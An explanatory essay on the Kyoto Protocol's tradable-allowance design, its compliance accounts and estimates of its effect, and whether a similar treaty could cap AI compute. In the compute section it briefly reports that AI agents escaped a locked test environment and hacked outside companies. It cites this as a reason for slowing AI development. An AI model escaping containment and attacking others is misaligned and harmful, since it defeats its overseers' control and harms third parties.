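# International agreements with tradable allowances: what the Kyoto Protocol and its successors show, and whether the design could limit AI compute

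## What is a treaty with tradable allowances, and why would anyone apply one to AI?

A treaty with tradable allowances sets a limit on some activity for each member country, divides the limit into units, and lets countries buy and sell the units. The best-known example is the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that set numerical limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Some writers on AI policy now propose the same design for compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. For example, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* suggests a cap on the compute available for the riskiest AI projects, with permits that developers could trade.

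### Targets, allowances and credits

A binding target is a number that a state has a legal duty to meet. The Kyoto Protocol has the typical wording: industrialised countries "shall" ensure that their emissions "do not exceed their assigned amounts" (United Nations, 1997). A pledge is weaker because it only states what someone intends to do. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own emissions target and must report on it, but has no legal duty to hit it. Companies also make pledges, as six AI firms did in September 2026 when they signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

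A state that misses a binding target has broken international law, but no police force will make it comply. The consequences depend on the treaty's own rules and on how much the other members care.

The cap is the total amount of the activity the agreement permits in a period. An allowance is a tradable right to one unit within the cap, which under Kyoto meant one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. At the end of the period (Kyoto's first ran from 2008 to 2012), each country needs enough allowances to cover what it emitted. A country with spare allowances can sell them. The seller then has to emit less than its original limit, the buyer may emit more, and the total allowed stays the same.

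A credit, unlike an allowance, is a tradable unit awarded for a reduction below an estimated baseline, usually in a country that has no cap. Suppose a factory in such a country installs cleaner equipment, earns a credit for one tonne and sells it to a government that has a cap. The buyer may now emit one more tonne, but the factory's country has no cap from which to deduct one. If the factory would have bought the equipment anyway, world emissions go up by a tonne. Kyoto therefore allowed credits only for reductions "additional to any that would occur" without the project, a condition known as additionality. Checking it means estimating what emissions would have been without the project, which nobody can observe.

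Another weakness of a cap that covers only some countries is that it can increase the capped activity in the others, which economists call leakage. If a steelworks closes in a country with a limit and its customers switch to steel from a country without one, some of the emissions move to the second country.

### Why trade lowers the cost

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each cut their emissions by 10 units. Cutting q units costs q² in A and 3q² in B, so the same cut is three times as expensive in B. Perhaps A still burns a lot of coal that it could replace cheaply, while B replaced its coal years ago.

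Without trade, A pays 10² = 100 and B pays 3 × 10² = 300, for a total of 400. The cost of a small further cut is 2q in A and 6q in B, which at 10 units comes to 20 in A and 60 in B. Shifting cuts from B to A therefore saves money until these two costs are equal, which happens when 2a = 6b, where a and b are the cuts made by A and B. Since the cuts must still add up to 20, A cuts 15 and B cuts 5. Both then face a cost of 30 for the next unit, so allowances trade at 30.

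| | Units cut | Cost of own cuts | Allowance trade | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without trade | 10 | 100 | none | 100 |
| B, without trade | 10 | 300 | none | 300 |
| A, with trade | 15 | 225 | sells 5 for 150 | 75 |
| B, with trade | 5 | 75 | buys 5 for 150 | 225 |

The total cost falls from 400 to 300, and both countries are better off. Emissions fall by the same 20 units with or without trade. Trade makes a given cap cheaper to meet but doesn't tighten it, although governments may be willing to set a lower cap if meeting it is cheaper.

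In this simple model, the initial allocation of allowances affects only who pays. Suppose the treaty had asked B to cut all 20 units and A to cut none. A would still cut 15 and B 5, at the same price of 30, because those are still the cheapest cuts. But A would now sell 15 allowances for 450, spend 225 on its own cuts and make a profit of 225, while B would pay 525. Negotiators can therefore attract a reluctant country by giving it a generous allocation at the other members' expense. If the allocation is too generous, and the country's limit is higher than anything it would have emitted, it can sell the surplus allowances without cutting at all. Climate negotiators call this surplus hot air.

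The example assumes that both countries measure honestly, that neither manipulates the price, and that a buyer can trust the seller to stay within its reduced limit. A regulator can ensure most of this within one country, but trading between countries requires new institutions to do so.

### The free-rider problem

A country that cuts its emissions pays for the whole cut but receives only a small part of the benefit, because every other country shares the cooler climate. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, and if they make none, its own cut makes little difference. Staying out is therefore cheaper whatever the others do. Every government can reason this way, so they may all do very little, even if each would prefer that everyone acted.

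Governments routinely solve this problem at home by taxing or fining people, but no world government can tax or fine states. A treaty applies only to the states that consent to it, and they can usually withdraw.

In the example, trade lowers B's bill from 300 to 225, but B would pay nothing if it stayed outside the treaty, so trade alone gives it no financial reason to join. A treaty has to offer members something that outsiders do not get, penalize countries that stay outside, or rely on governments that want the result enough to pay for it.

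Kyoto's negotiators dealt with one part of this, the fear of being among the few who act. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*, the treaty would take effect only once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This rule also allowed a few large emitters to hold up the treaty. When the United States and Australia made clear early on that they would not ratify, almost every other developed country had to ratify for the treaty to take effect.

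### From the climate convention to Paris

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992. It gave them a common objective and a duty to report their emissions, but set no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, added binding limits for industrialised countries, intended to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, took on no numerical targets.

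The protocol took more than seven years to enter into force. According to the United Nations list of ratifications, most of western Europe joined on 31 May 2002, Japan a few days later, and Russia only on 18 November 2004. Russia's ratification met the 55% condition, and the protocol took effect ninety days later, on 16 February 2005. In the same year the European Union opened its own carbon market, in which companies hold and trade the allowances. The Paris Agreement followed in 2015, with nearly every country taking part and choosing its own target. It has more participants than Kyoto but less legal force, and whether that was a good trade-off is still disputed.

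Sixteen years passed between the 1992 convention and the first year in which a national limit applied. Negotiations over nuclear technology moved somewhat faster. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) count seven years from the first American proposals for international control in 1946 to the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, took three more years to negotiate and another to enter into force. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio doubt that governments have that long with AI.

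### Compute, and why governments might be able to limit it

AI companies run their systems on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

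One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but there are so many inferences that they use most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites estimates of 80 to 90% from the chip designer Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. Those figures are some years old, but they still matter for anyone drafting a cap, because a limit on large training runs would leave most AI computing unrestricted, while a limit on chips would cover all of it.

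The compute used in a training run is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. People often confuse this count with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of those years, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would take nearly five months to reach the threshold and would draw more than 25 megawatts of power.

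One reason to limit compute, rather than the software or skills that go into AI, is that using more compute in training has reliably produced more capable models. Developers have therefore bought more of it, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The amount of computing a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so much of the growth came from spending on larger clusters.

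The other reason is practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- Detectability: a large cluster needs a big building, a power connection and permits, all of which leave traces.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.
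- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- Concentration: a handful of firms dominate chip design, the most advanced lithography machines and manufacturing, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the leading chips.

Algorithms have none of these properties. Once somebody publishes one, anyone can copy it for nothing, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute use also leaves records. Christoph points out that cloud companies, which rent out chips, already track their customers' use by the hour to bill them, and compares this to measuring carbon at the smokestack.

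Compute is somewhat harder to monitor than the smokestack comparison suggests. A satellite image may show a data centre but not what the chips inside are doing, and an owner could hide a centre underground or inside another industrial site. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. The more serious problem is that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date, and some improvements to a finished model need very little compute. Christoph concedes that compute is not itself a harm.

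National rules would not be enough. Bernabei and colleagues argue that a country gains little by keeping chips from criminals at home if the criminals can get them abroad, and that the supply chain runs through too many countries for any one to manage alone.

Limits are under discussion in 2026 because of two developments. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited both as reasons for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI progress. Compute is one of the few places where governments could try to impose such a slowdown and check on each other.

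Proposals to slow AI development quickly run into the free-rider problem. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who publicised the objection that a country which slows down lets its adversaries catch up. Amodei largely accepts this, and wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, unless China slows down too. Staying out of a climate treaty saves a country money, but staying out of a compute treaty may also let it overtake the members, which is a much stronger reason to refuse to join and a reason for members to leave.

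But a country that restrains its AI development also protects itself, because a system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous to the country that built it. Amodei also thinks each side would lose little from a modest mutual slowdown. In remarks quoted by ABC News in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison holds only if the United States and China can count each other's chips about as well as the United States and the Soviet Union could count launchers.

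## How did the Kyoto Protocol turn national targets into tradable units?

Before countries could trade emission allowances, they had to agree how many each would receive, how to measure each country's emissions, and how to record who held which allowances. Negotiators settled the number of allowances in Kyoto in December 1997, mostly in the last few days of the meeting. The measurement and recording rules took until 2001, when governments agreed a long rulebook, the Marrakesh Accords. They formally adopted it in 2005, after the treaty had taken effect.

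### Bargaining over the targets

Countries' opening proposals were far apart. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, records that small island states wanted industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide by 20% by 2005. The European Union proposed a 15% cut by 2010 and Japan proposed 5%, while the United States offered only to return to its 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.

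Almost everyone accepted 1990 as the base year for measuring cuts. The climate convention already used it, and data for earlier years were incomplete. Japan suggested 1995 late in the talks, but Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired them, did not want to reopen one of the few settled questions. Former communist countries could choose an earlier base year, from before their economies collapsed. Poland and Bulgaria used 1988, for example, and Hungary used its average emissions from 1985 to 1987. Emissions were higher in those years, so these countries received more allowances.

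Some governments wanted a formula that would fit each country's target to its circumstances. They never agreed on one, and they tended to propose formulas that favoured their own countries. Norway and Iceland, which have plenty of hydropower, wanted easier targets for countries with a large share of renewable energy. Australia wanted easier targets for countries with growing populations and exports that rely heavily on fossil fuels.

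Estrada gave governments until 3 p.m. on 9 December to submit their figures. None did, so he wrote a list himself from what he knew of their positions, putting the EU about halfway between its own offer and the American one. Several delegations argued with him that night, and his next draft left the figures blank. Near the end of the final session, he invited delegations to bring their figures to the podium, and the secretariat filled in whatever they handed over. The meeting adopted the list without debate, although Iceland said its target was unattainable.

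| | Chairman's list, 9 December | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Russia, Ukraine | −5% | 0% |
| New Zealand | 0% | 0% |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

The final targets added up to a cut of 5.2%. Estrada had hoped for 6%, but Russia and Ukraine took weaker targets than he had proposed. Their economies had shrunk so much since 1990 that a target of 0% left them with a large surplus of allowances, known as hot air. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) puts the surplus at 2.2 billion tonnes a year across all members. The targets were pledges that became binding when governments wrote them into the treaty. No one had worked out what each country could fairly or cheaply do, and the accounting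 rules had to use the targets as agreed.

### How the EU shared its target

The EU's 8% was a joint target. Its members had already divided their earlier offer of a 15% cut among themselves, with national targets ranging from a 30% cut for Luxembourg to a 40% increase for Portugal. Poorer members such as Portugal, Greece, Spain and Ireland had refused a uniform cut because they feared it would hold back their development. Other countries found this hard to accept because the EU was demanding uniform targets for everyone else. Australia replied by proposing targets between −30% and +40%.

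The treaty let any group of countries pool their targets if they notified the secretariat of each member's share. Each member then calculated its allowances from its share instead of the percentage in the treaty. The European Commission (2001) proposed that the EU ratify the treaty and require every member to keep to its share.

If the group missed its target, the treaty made each member responsible for its own share, together with the European Community, the EU's legal arm at the time. Schiele (2010), in *The European Union and quantified emission limitation and reduction commitments*, found that the treaty lists an 8% cut for the Community as well as for each member, so on a literal reading the Community owed a second 8% on top of theirs. The official accounting did not follow that reading. The climate convention secretariat's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions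 and Assigned Amount* (UNFCCC, 2008) treats a group as compliant if its members' combined emissions stay within their combined allowances.

### The American demand for trading

The United States was the main advocate of trading. It already had a market in allowances for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and its negotiators used it as their model. In July 1996 Timothy Wirth, a senior State Department official, announced that the United States would press for emissions trading alongside legally binding targets.

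Developing countries were suspicious of trading. They called it a peripheral issue as long as nobody knew how deep the cuts would be, and they objected to any wording that implied a right to emit. The Americans had spoken of emission "budgets". Negotiators tried "defined amount" before settling on "assigned amount", which is why Kyoto's national allowance is called an assigned amount unit, or AAU. They left the trading rules to later talks. The United States had asked for the market but never used it because it stayed out of the treaty.

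### From a percentage to a number of units

The Marrakesh rules, which appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), turn a target into a quantity with one multiplication:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The five stands for the five years of the commitment period, 2008 to 2012. The EU originally wanted a single-year target, but the United States argued for a total over several years because a cold winter or an economic boom can raise emissions in any one year. Under the five-year total, a country could exceed its annual average in one year and make up for it in another.

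Base-year emissions cover energy, industrial processes, solvents, agriculture and waste. The rules convert each of the six gases covered into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The EU and the developing countries had wanted to cover only carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. They accepted three groups of industrial gases after the United States suggested that countries could use 1995 as the base year for those. Emissions of the industrial gases had risen in many countries since 1990, so the later year made the target easier to meet.

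Forests and farmland have separate rules. In most cases they do not count towards the base, but a country can earn extra units if, for example, new forests absorb carbon during the commitment period, and it must give up units if clearing forests releases more carbon than new forests absorb. Australia secured an exception in the final session, when Estrada read out its text and nobody objected. The exception let a country whose land and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 add the emissions from clearing land to its base, which increased its allowance.

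Each country had to submit its calculation by the start of 2007, or within a year of joining if that was later. A team of experts reviewed it, and the secretariat recorded the result, which nobody could change for the rest of the period. The country could then issue its AAUs, one for each tonne.

### Measuring emissions

Allowances restrain a country only if someone checks what it emits. Every country with a target had to make one national body responsible for estimating its emissions by source and gas, and had to submit this inventory by 15 April each year. The methods came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

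International experts reviewed each inventory, usually from documents, although every country could expect at least one visit during the commitment period. They examined the data and methods but did not measure emissions themselves. If they found a gap or an unsuitable method, the government could correct it. If it did not, the experts could recommend their own figure, called an adjustment. A government that rejected the adjustment could take the dispute to the treaty's Compliance Committee.

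Adjustments always went against the country. The reviewers chose a low emissions figure for the base year, which reduced its allowances, and a high figure for any year of the commitment period, which increased the number of units it needed. A government therefore gained nothing by leaving a gap in its data for the reviewers to fill.

### Registries and the transaction log

Each country kept its units in a national registry, an electronic database that worked much like a bank's. Every unit had a serial number showing the commitment period, the country that issued it and the type of unit, and it could be in only one account at a time. Governments could let companies open accounts too, but the governments remained responsible for meeting the national target. When a German company sold an allowance to a French one in the EU's carbon market, for instance, a Kyoto unit also had to move between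 the two national registries.

A computer system run by the secretariat, the international transaction log, checked every transfer before it went through:

1. The seller's registry gave the transfer a number and sent the details to the log and to the buyer's registry.
2. The log checked whether anyone had already used or cancelled the units, whether they also appeared in another registry, whether both countries had permission to trade, and whether the seller would keep enough units for itself.
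3. If the log found a problem, the seller's registry had to stop the transfer. If it went ahead anyway, nobody could use the units to meet a target until the countries had sorted out the problem.
4. If the log found nothing wrong, the registries completed the transfer and reported back, and the log published the record.

These checks could catch a country that tried to use the same unit twice, but they could not show whether it had reported its emissions honestly. Checking that depended on the inventories and their reviewers. A compute treaty would also need both a ledger of permits and a reliable count of the chips each country runs, and the ledger would be much easier to build.

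### Three ways to obtain more units

A country that emitted more than its assigned amount could make up the difference through three "mechanisms".

The simplest, under Article 17 of the treaty, is trading between states that have targets, which leaves the total unchanged.

Joint Implementation, under Article 6, allowed a government or company to pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target and receive emission reduction units (ERUs). The host country created each ERU by converting one of its own AAUs, or a removal unit (RMU) earned for carbon absorbed by forests and land. It did this by changing the unit type in the serial number and adding a project number. Because the host gave up one unit for each ERU, the total again stayed the same, and a host that needed all its units lost out if it rewarded a reduction that never happened. A host with good enough records could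 approve projects itself. Other hosts had to use an accredited independent auditor overseen by an international committee, and any host could choose that option.

The Clean Development Mechanism, under Article 12, awarded credits called certified emission reductions (CERs) for projects in developing countries. CERs were new units, not converted AAUs, so they raised the combined limit on the industrialised countries. The rules were therefore stricter. Outside auditors had to confirm each project's plans and later its results, and an international executive board had to register the project and issue the units.

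Governments had little time to think the Clean Development Mechanism through. A small group developed it in private from a Brazilian proposal for a fund, and the first official text appeared on 9 December, the same day as Estrada's list of targets. In the final session, France objected to a clause under which reductions made from 2000 onwards "can" count, and suggested inserting the word "not". The clause stayed in, with a promise to study its implications the following year.

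| Unit | Where it comes from | Effect on the total | How much a country could save for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAU | The country's own target | Sets it | No limit |
| ERU | A project in another country with a target | None | Up to 2.5% of its assigned amount |
| CER | A project in a developing country | Raises it | Up to 2.5% of its assigned amount |
| RMU | Forests and land in a country with a target | Raises it | None |

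All four units represent one tonne, and a country could use any of them to meet its target. This made the limits on saving, or banking, units fairly easy to avoid. A country with spare units could use its ERUs, CERs and RMUs first and save its AAUs, which it could bank without limit. The United States had also wanted to let countries borrow units from a future period, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

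### Who could trade, and how much

To use the mechanisms in full, a country had to be a member of the treaty, have an agreed assigned amount, and keep a working inventory system and registry. It also had to submit its latest inventory and an account of its units. The rules spelled out when an inventory was too poor. A country failed if, for example:

- it was more than six weeks late;
- it left out a source that made up 7% or more of its emissions;
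- the reviewers' adjustments for one year came to more than 7% of the emissions it had reported.

A country became eligible automatically 16 months after submitting its first report, unless the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee ruled against it. If it later lost that status, it could neither buy nor sell units under Article 17, nor use CERs to meet its target. The threat of losing eligibility was a practical way to encourage honest reporting because the transaction log could block a country's transfers, but it gave little incentive to a country that had no need to trade.

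The treaty was also supposed to limit buying. It requires trading to be "supplemental" to domestic action, which under UNFCCC guidance means that domestic action must make up a significant part of a country's effort. But governments never agreed on a percentage, and countries could buy as many units as they liked from one another. They had to explain in their reports how their purchases added to domestic action. If the explanation was weak, the question went to the Compliance Committee's advisory branch, which could not impose penalties.

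Selling had a firmer limit. A government might sell too many units, spend the money and leave its successors to deal with the shortage, while the buyers went on using the units. The Marrakesh rules therefore required each country to keep a commitment period reserve, a minimum number of units that it could not sell. The reserve was the lower of two figures:

- 90% of the assigned amount;
- five times the emissions in the most recently reviewed inventory.

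For most countries, 90% of the assigned amount was the lower figure, so they could sell at most a tenth of their original units, plus any they had acquired. The second figure mattered for countries with large surpluses. For example, a country with 500 million units that emitted only 60 million tonnes a year would have to keep 300 million units, enough for five years of emissions, rather than 450 million, which is 90% of its units. It could then sell 200 million, its whole surplus. If a later inventory showed emissions of 70 million tonnes, its required reserve would rise to 350 million, and it would have 30 days after a notice from the secretariat to bring its holdings up to that level.

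The reserve limited overselling but did not prevent it, because a country that expected to need all its units could still sell a tenth of them.

### One country's account

For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) in 1990 might have a target of 92% of that level but reduce its emissions to only 95 Mt a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned amount | 100 Mt × 0.92 × 5 | 460 million units |
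| Reserve, first figure | 0.9 × 460 million | 414 million units |
| Reserve, second figure | 95 Mt × 5 | 475 million units |
| Reserve that applies | the lower figure | 414 million units |
| Emissions, 2008 to 2012 | 95 Mt × 5 | 475 Mt |
| Units to buy | 475 million − 460 million | 15 million units |

The country has cut its emissions by 5% instead of 8%. The 3% shortfall is 3 Mt a year, or 15 Mt over the five years. According to Shishlov and colleagues, nine of the 36 countries that took full part in the first period had to use the mechanisms to cover emissions above their targets.

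The reserve still lets this country sell units it will need. It could sell 46 million units during the period, which would bring its holdings down to exactly 414 million. It would then be 61 million units short and would have to buy that many from someone else, perhaps at a higher price.

The final emissions total came late, because countries submitted their inventories for 2012 in 2014 and experts then had to review them. If the experts raised the estimate for one year by 2 Mt, this country would have to find 17 million units instead of 15 million. The rules therefore gave countries another 100 days to trade after the last review was complete, so that governments could buy the units they lacked once they knew their final emissions.

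Before the 100 days ended, the country had to prove that it had met its target by retiring 475 million units, which meant moving them permanently into a retirement account in its registry. The reviewers compared the number of retired units with the country's emissions, and a country that fell short faced penalties, including a deduction from its allowances for the next period.

Suppose the country had bought 20 million CERs as a precaution, and the experts did not change its figures. It could retire all 20 million together with 455 million of its own AAUs, and ask to carry the remaining 5 million AAUs into the next period.

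## Did countries meet their Kyoto targets, and did the treaty cut emissions?

A country met its Kyoto target if it retired enough units to cover its emissions. It could do that even if the treaty changed nothing, because its emissions might have fallen for other reasons or it might have bought units that nobody else needed. There are fairly good accounts of whether countries complied. To work out whether the treaty cut emissions, economists have to estimate what countries would have emitted without it, and those who have tried disagree.

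### The accounts for 2008 to 2012

All 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, according to the final data used in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. Nine of them needed the trading mechanisms to do so: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Together, these nine exceeded their targets by only about 1% of the annual emissions that the treaty capped, according to the journal's press release, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016). Compliance cost the EU at most 0.1% of its GDP and Japan less, between a quarter and a tenth of what experts had predicted after 1997.

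Japan was one of the few countries that bought units mainly because it needed them to meet its target. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) reports that Japan had bought 226 million AAUs and held 172 million project credits by the end of 2013. Most other trading took place between companies in the EU's carbon market. The 15 western European states that shared the EU's target would have met it together without buying any units.

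The 36 countries beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) a year. Their targets added up to a 4% cut, and by the treaty's accounting they achieved 24%. Shishlov and colleagues estimated how much of this margin came from hot air, from the rules on forests and land, and from the absence of the United States and Canada. Subtracting their figures one after another gives:

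| | Combined result, gigatonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Under the treaty's rules | 2.4 below the limit |
| Without hot air (2.2) | 0.2 below |
| Also without the land-use rules (0.4) | 0.2 above |
| Also with the United States and Canada (1.0) | 1.2 above |

According to the study, no single one of these factors decided whether the group met its target. Without hot air, the group would still have complied, but barely. If all three factors had been absent, it would have missed its target by a wide margin. The Clean Development Mechanism supplied credits for another 0.3 gigatonnes a year, which would have covered a gap of 0.2 gigatonnes but not one of 1.2.

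Morel and Shishlov, who worked with data that experts had not yet fully reviewed, found that Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia met their targets only because of the land-use rules. The exception for land clearing that Australia secured in the final session at Kyoto added 31.6% to its base-year emissions, far more than the 8% increase its official target allowed. Governments agreed at Marrakesh to let a small country leave out carbon dioxide from a single large industrial project, and Iceland used this exemption to leave out about 14% of its emissions.

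The United States and Canada both emitted more than their targets, but neither counts against the record of full compliance, because the US never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew before the final accounting. If both had taken part and emitted as much as they did, they would have needed to buy many of the other members' spare units, and the group's margin would have shrunk from 2.4 gigatonnes to 1.4.

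### Where the surplus came from and who bought it

Morel and Shishlov's figure of 2.2 gigatonnes of hot air is the whole fall in the former communist countries' annual emissions between the base year and 1997, a period in which much of their heavy industry closed. If negotiators had deducted this amount from these countries' limits, the 36 members would have needed to cut their emissions by 22.5% instead of 4%.

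The deduction is easier to justify now than it was in 1997, when nobody knew how quickly these economies would recover. A strong recovery powered by coal would have used up part of the surplus, but their emissions rose only a little. Ukraine alone had a surplus of 2.6 billion units for the period and still had about 2.1 billion of them at the end of 2013, after its sales and conversions.

Negotiators knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it. When the US stayed out, the sellers lost their biggest prospective buyer. The remaining buyers also had a problem with public opinion, because buying the surplus, known as "hot air", let them emit more without requiring cuts anywhere else.

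Some governments tried to deal with this through green investment schemes, in which the seller promised to spend the money on cutting emissions at home. Japan bought AAUs from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia under such schemes. Estonia made 21 of these deals with several buyers, selling 72.6 million units for €388 million, or about €5.30 each. To keep the sales from raising total emissions, Estonia would have had to cut an additional tonne for every €5.30 it received. That may have been possible by insulating buildings, where savings continue for decades, but the buyer could emit the extra tonne straight away.

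The schemes were small compared with the surplus. Ukraine sold an estimated 47 million units through them, less than 2% of its surplus. Russia and Ukraine made more use of Joint Implementation, which let them convert spare AAUs into project credits. Together they issued over 90% of the 830 million credits of this type. A country with a large surplus lost nothing by approving a weak project, so it had little reason to check whether the cuts were real.

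Negotiators could create hot air in a compute treaty as well. For example, they might base a country's limit on the data centres it has announced, even if export controls or a shortage of electricity will stop it from building some of them. The country could then sell the unused allowances without switching off any chips.

### What would members have emitted without the treaty?

The 24% fall in members' emissions had many causes besides the Soviet collapse. Morel and Shishlov found that services accounted for all of the members' economic growth since 1990, and that western members replaced some of their oil with gas. The financial crisis also reduced emissions, with developed countries' annual total falling by 1.5 gigatonnes between 2007 and 2009. Even the treaty's role in creating the EU's carbon market is unclear, because the EU approved the market in 2003, after it had accepted its Kyoto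 target but while the treaty's entry into force was still in doubt.

One way to isolate the treaty's effect is to compare the change in emissions in countries with and without targets, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If emissions fall by 3% in countries with targets and rise by 4% in similar countries without them, the estimated effect of the treaty is a cut of about 7 percentage points. The estimate is right only if emissions in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the treaty.

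In *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (2015), Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso applied this method to carbon dioxide emissions in 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. When they included all the countries, the treaty appeared to have cut emissions by 19% in those with targets. But most countries without targets were much poorer and growing faster, so this wasn't a fair comparison. The researchers then matched each country that had a target with a country without a target that had seemed about as likely to accept one, judging by the growth of its economy, population and emissions. This reduced the estimate to 10%, and weighting the matched countries differently reduced it to 7%, the figure they trust most. That is close to the 8% that Aichele and Felbermayr found in 2012 with a different method.

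The estimate fell by more than half as the comparison improved, so a still better match might reduce it further. A graph in the same study shows that average emissions in rich countries with and without Kyoto targets moved together until the early 1990s and then drifted apart, years before any country ratified the treaty. Some of the 7% could therefore be an older trend continuing. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso accept that rich countries might have made the same effort without Kyoto.

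Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the parallel-paths assumption is wrong. Emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before 1997, so a simple comparison credits Kyoto with a gap that would have opened anyway. They used synthetic control instead, a method that builds an artificial twin for each country from a weighted mix of places that had no target:

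twin's emissions = w₁ × emissions of place 1 + w₂ × emissions of place 2 + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses them so that the twin resembles the real country as closely as possible before ratification, both in its emissions and in features such as economic growth. Any difference between their emissions after ratification is the estimated effect of the treaty.

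For instance, a country's twin might be 60% one American state and 40% another. If emissions had since risen by 10% in the first state and fallen by 5% in the second, the twin's emissions would have risen by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4%. If the real country's emissions had fallen by 1%, the treaty's estimated effect would be a cut of 5 percentage points.

Even a good twin will diverge from the real country by chance, so Almer and Winkler also built twins for 19 places that had never had a target. They counted a country's gap as significant only if it was larger than the gaps for all 19 of these places, after allowing for how well each twin had fitted beforehand. A country would pass this test by luck about one time in 20.

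The study covered 15 western countries, including Canada, that accounted for roughly half of the 1990 emissions of all countries with binding targets. It found no significant cut in any of them when the twins were built from other countries, and only a temporary one, in Belgium in 2005, when they were built from American states. Using other starting dates, or measuring emissions per person or per unit of GDP, made little difference. The journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, also reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

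These results have weaknesses too. Judging by the twins made from American states, Norway's emissions in 2010 were 77% higher than they would have been without the treaty, a statistically significant difference. It is hard to see how a limit on emissions could have caused that increase, so something else probably happened in Norway that the mix of American states failed to capture. The method did detect the effect of communism's collapse on Poland's emissions, which shows that it can find a huge change but not that it can find one of 7%.

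*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a related method, generalized synthetic control, and estimated that ratifying countries emitted about 7% less than they would have without the treaty. The method estimates trends that countries share, lets each country respond to them differently, and averages the results over all countries with targets. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun said that studies of individual countries can miss the effect of a collective agreement.

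A 7% cut is hard to detect in one country because emissions also rise and fall with its economy, but the average of thirty countries is much steadier. Averaging can't fully explain the different results, though, because Almer and Winkler also averaged their 15 countries and found that actual emissions were, if anything, higher than those of the twins. The choice of countries and years probably matters too. Almer and Winkler left out eastern Europe, and their data stopped in 2010, in the middle of the first period, while Maamoun's ran to 2012.

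In the newest estimate, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) found that ratifying Kyoto reduced carbon dioxide emissions by about 9%. They used a version of difference-in-differences that allows for countries ratifying in different years. But they appear to treat every country that ratified as affected, including China and Fiji, which had no targets. Their estimate may be evidence about ratification in general, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a binding limit, so it does not settle the dispute.

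| | What stands in for a world without the treaty | Data | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Matched countries without targets | 1992–2009 | 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | A twin for each country, made from other countries or American states | 1980–2010 | No lasting cut |
| Maamoun | Trends estimated from countries without targets | 1995–2012 | 7% lower |
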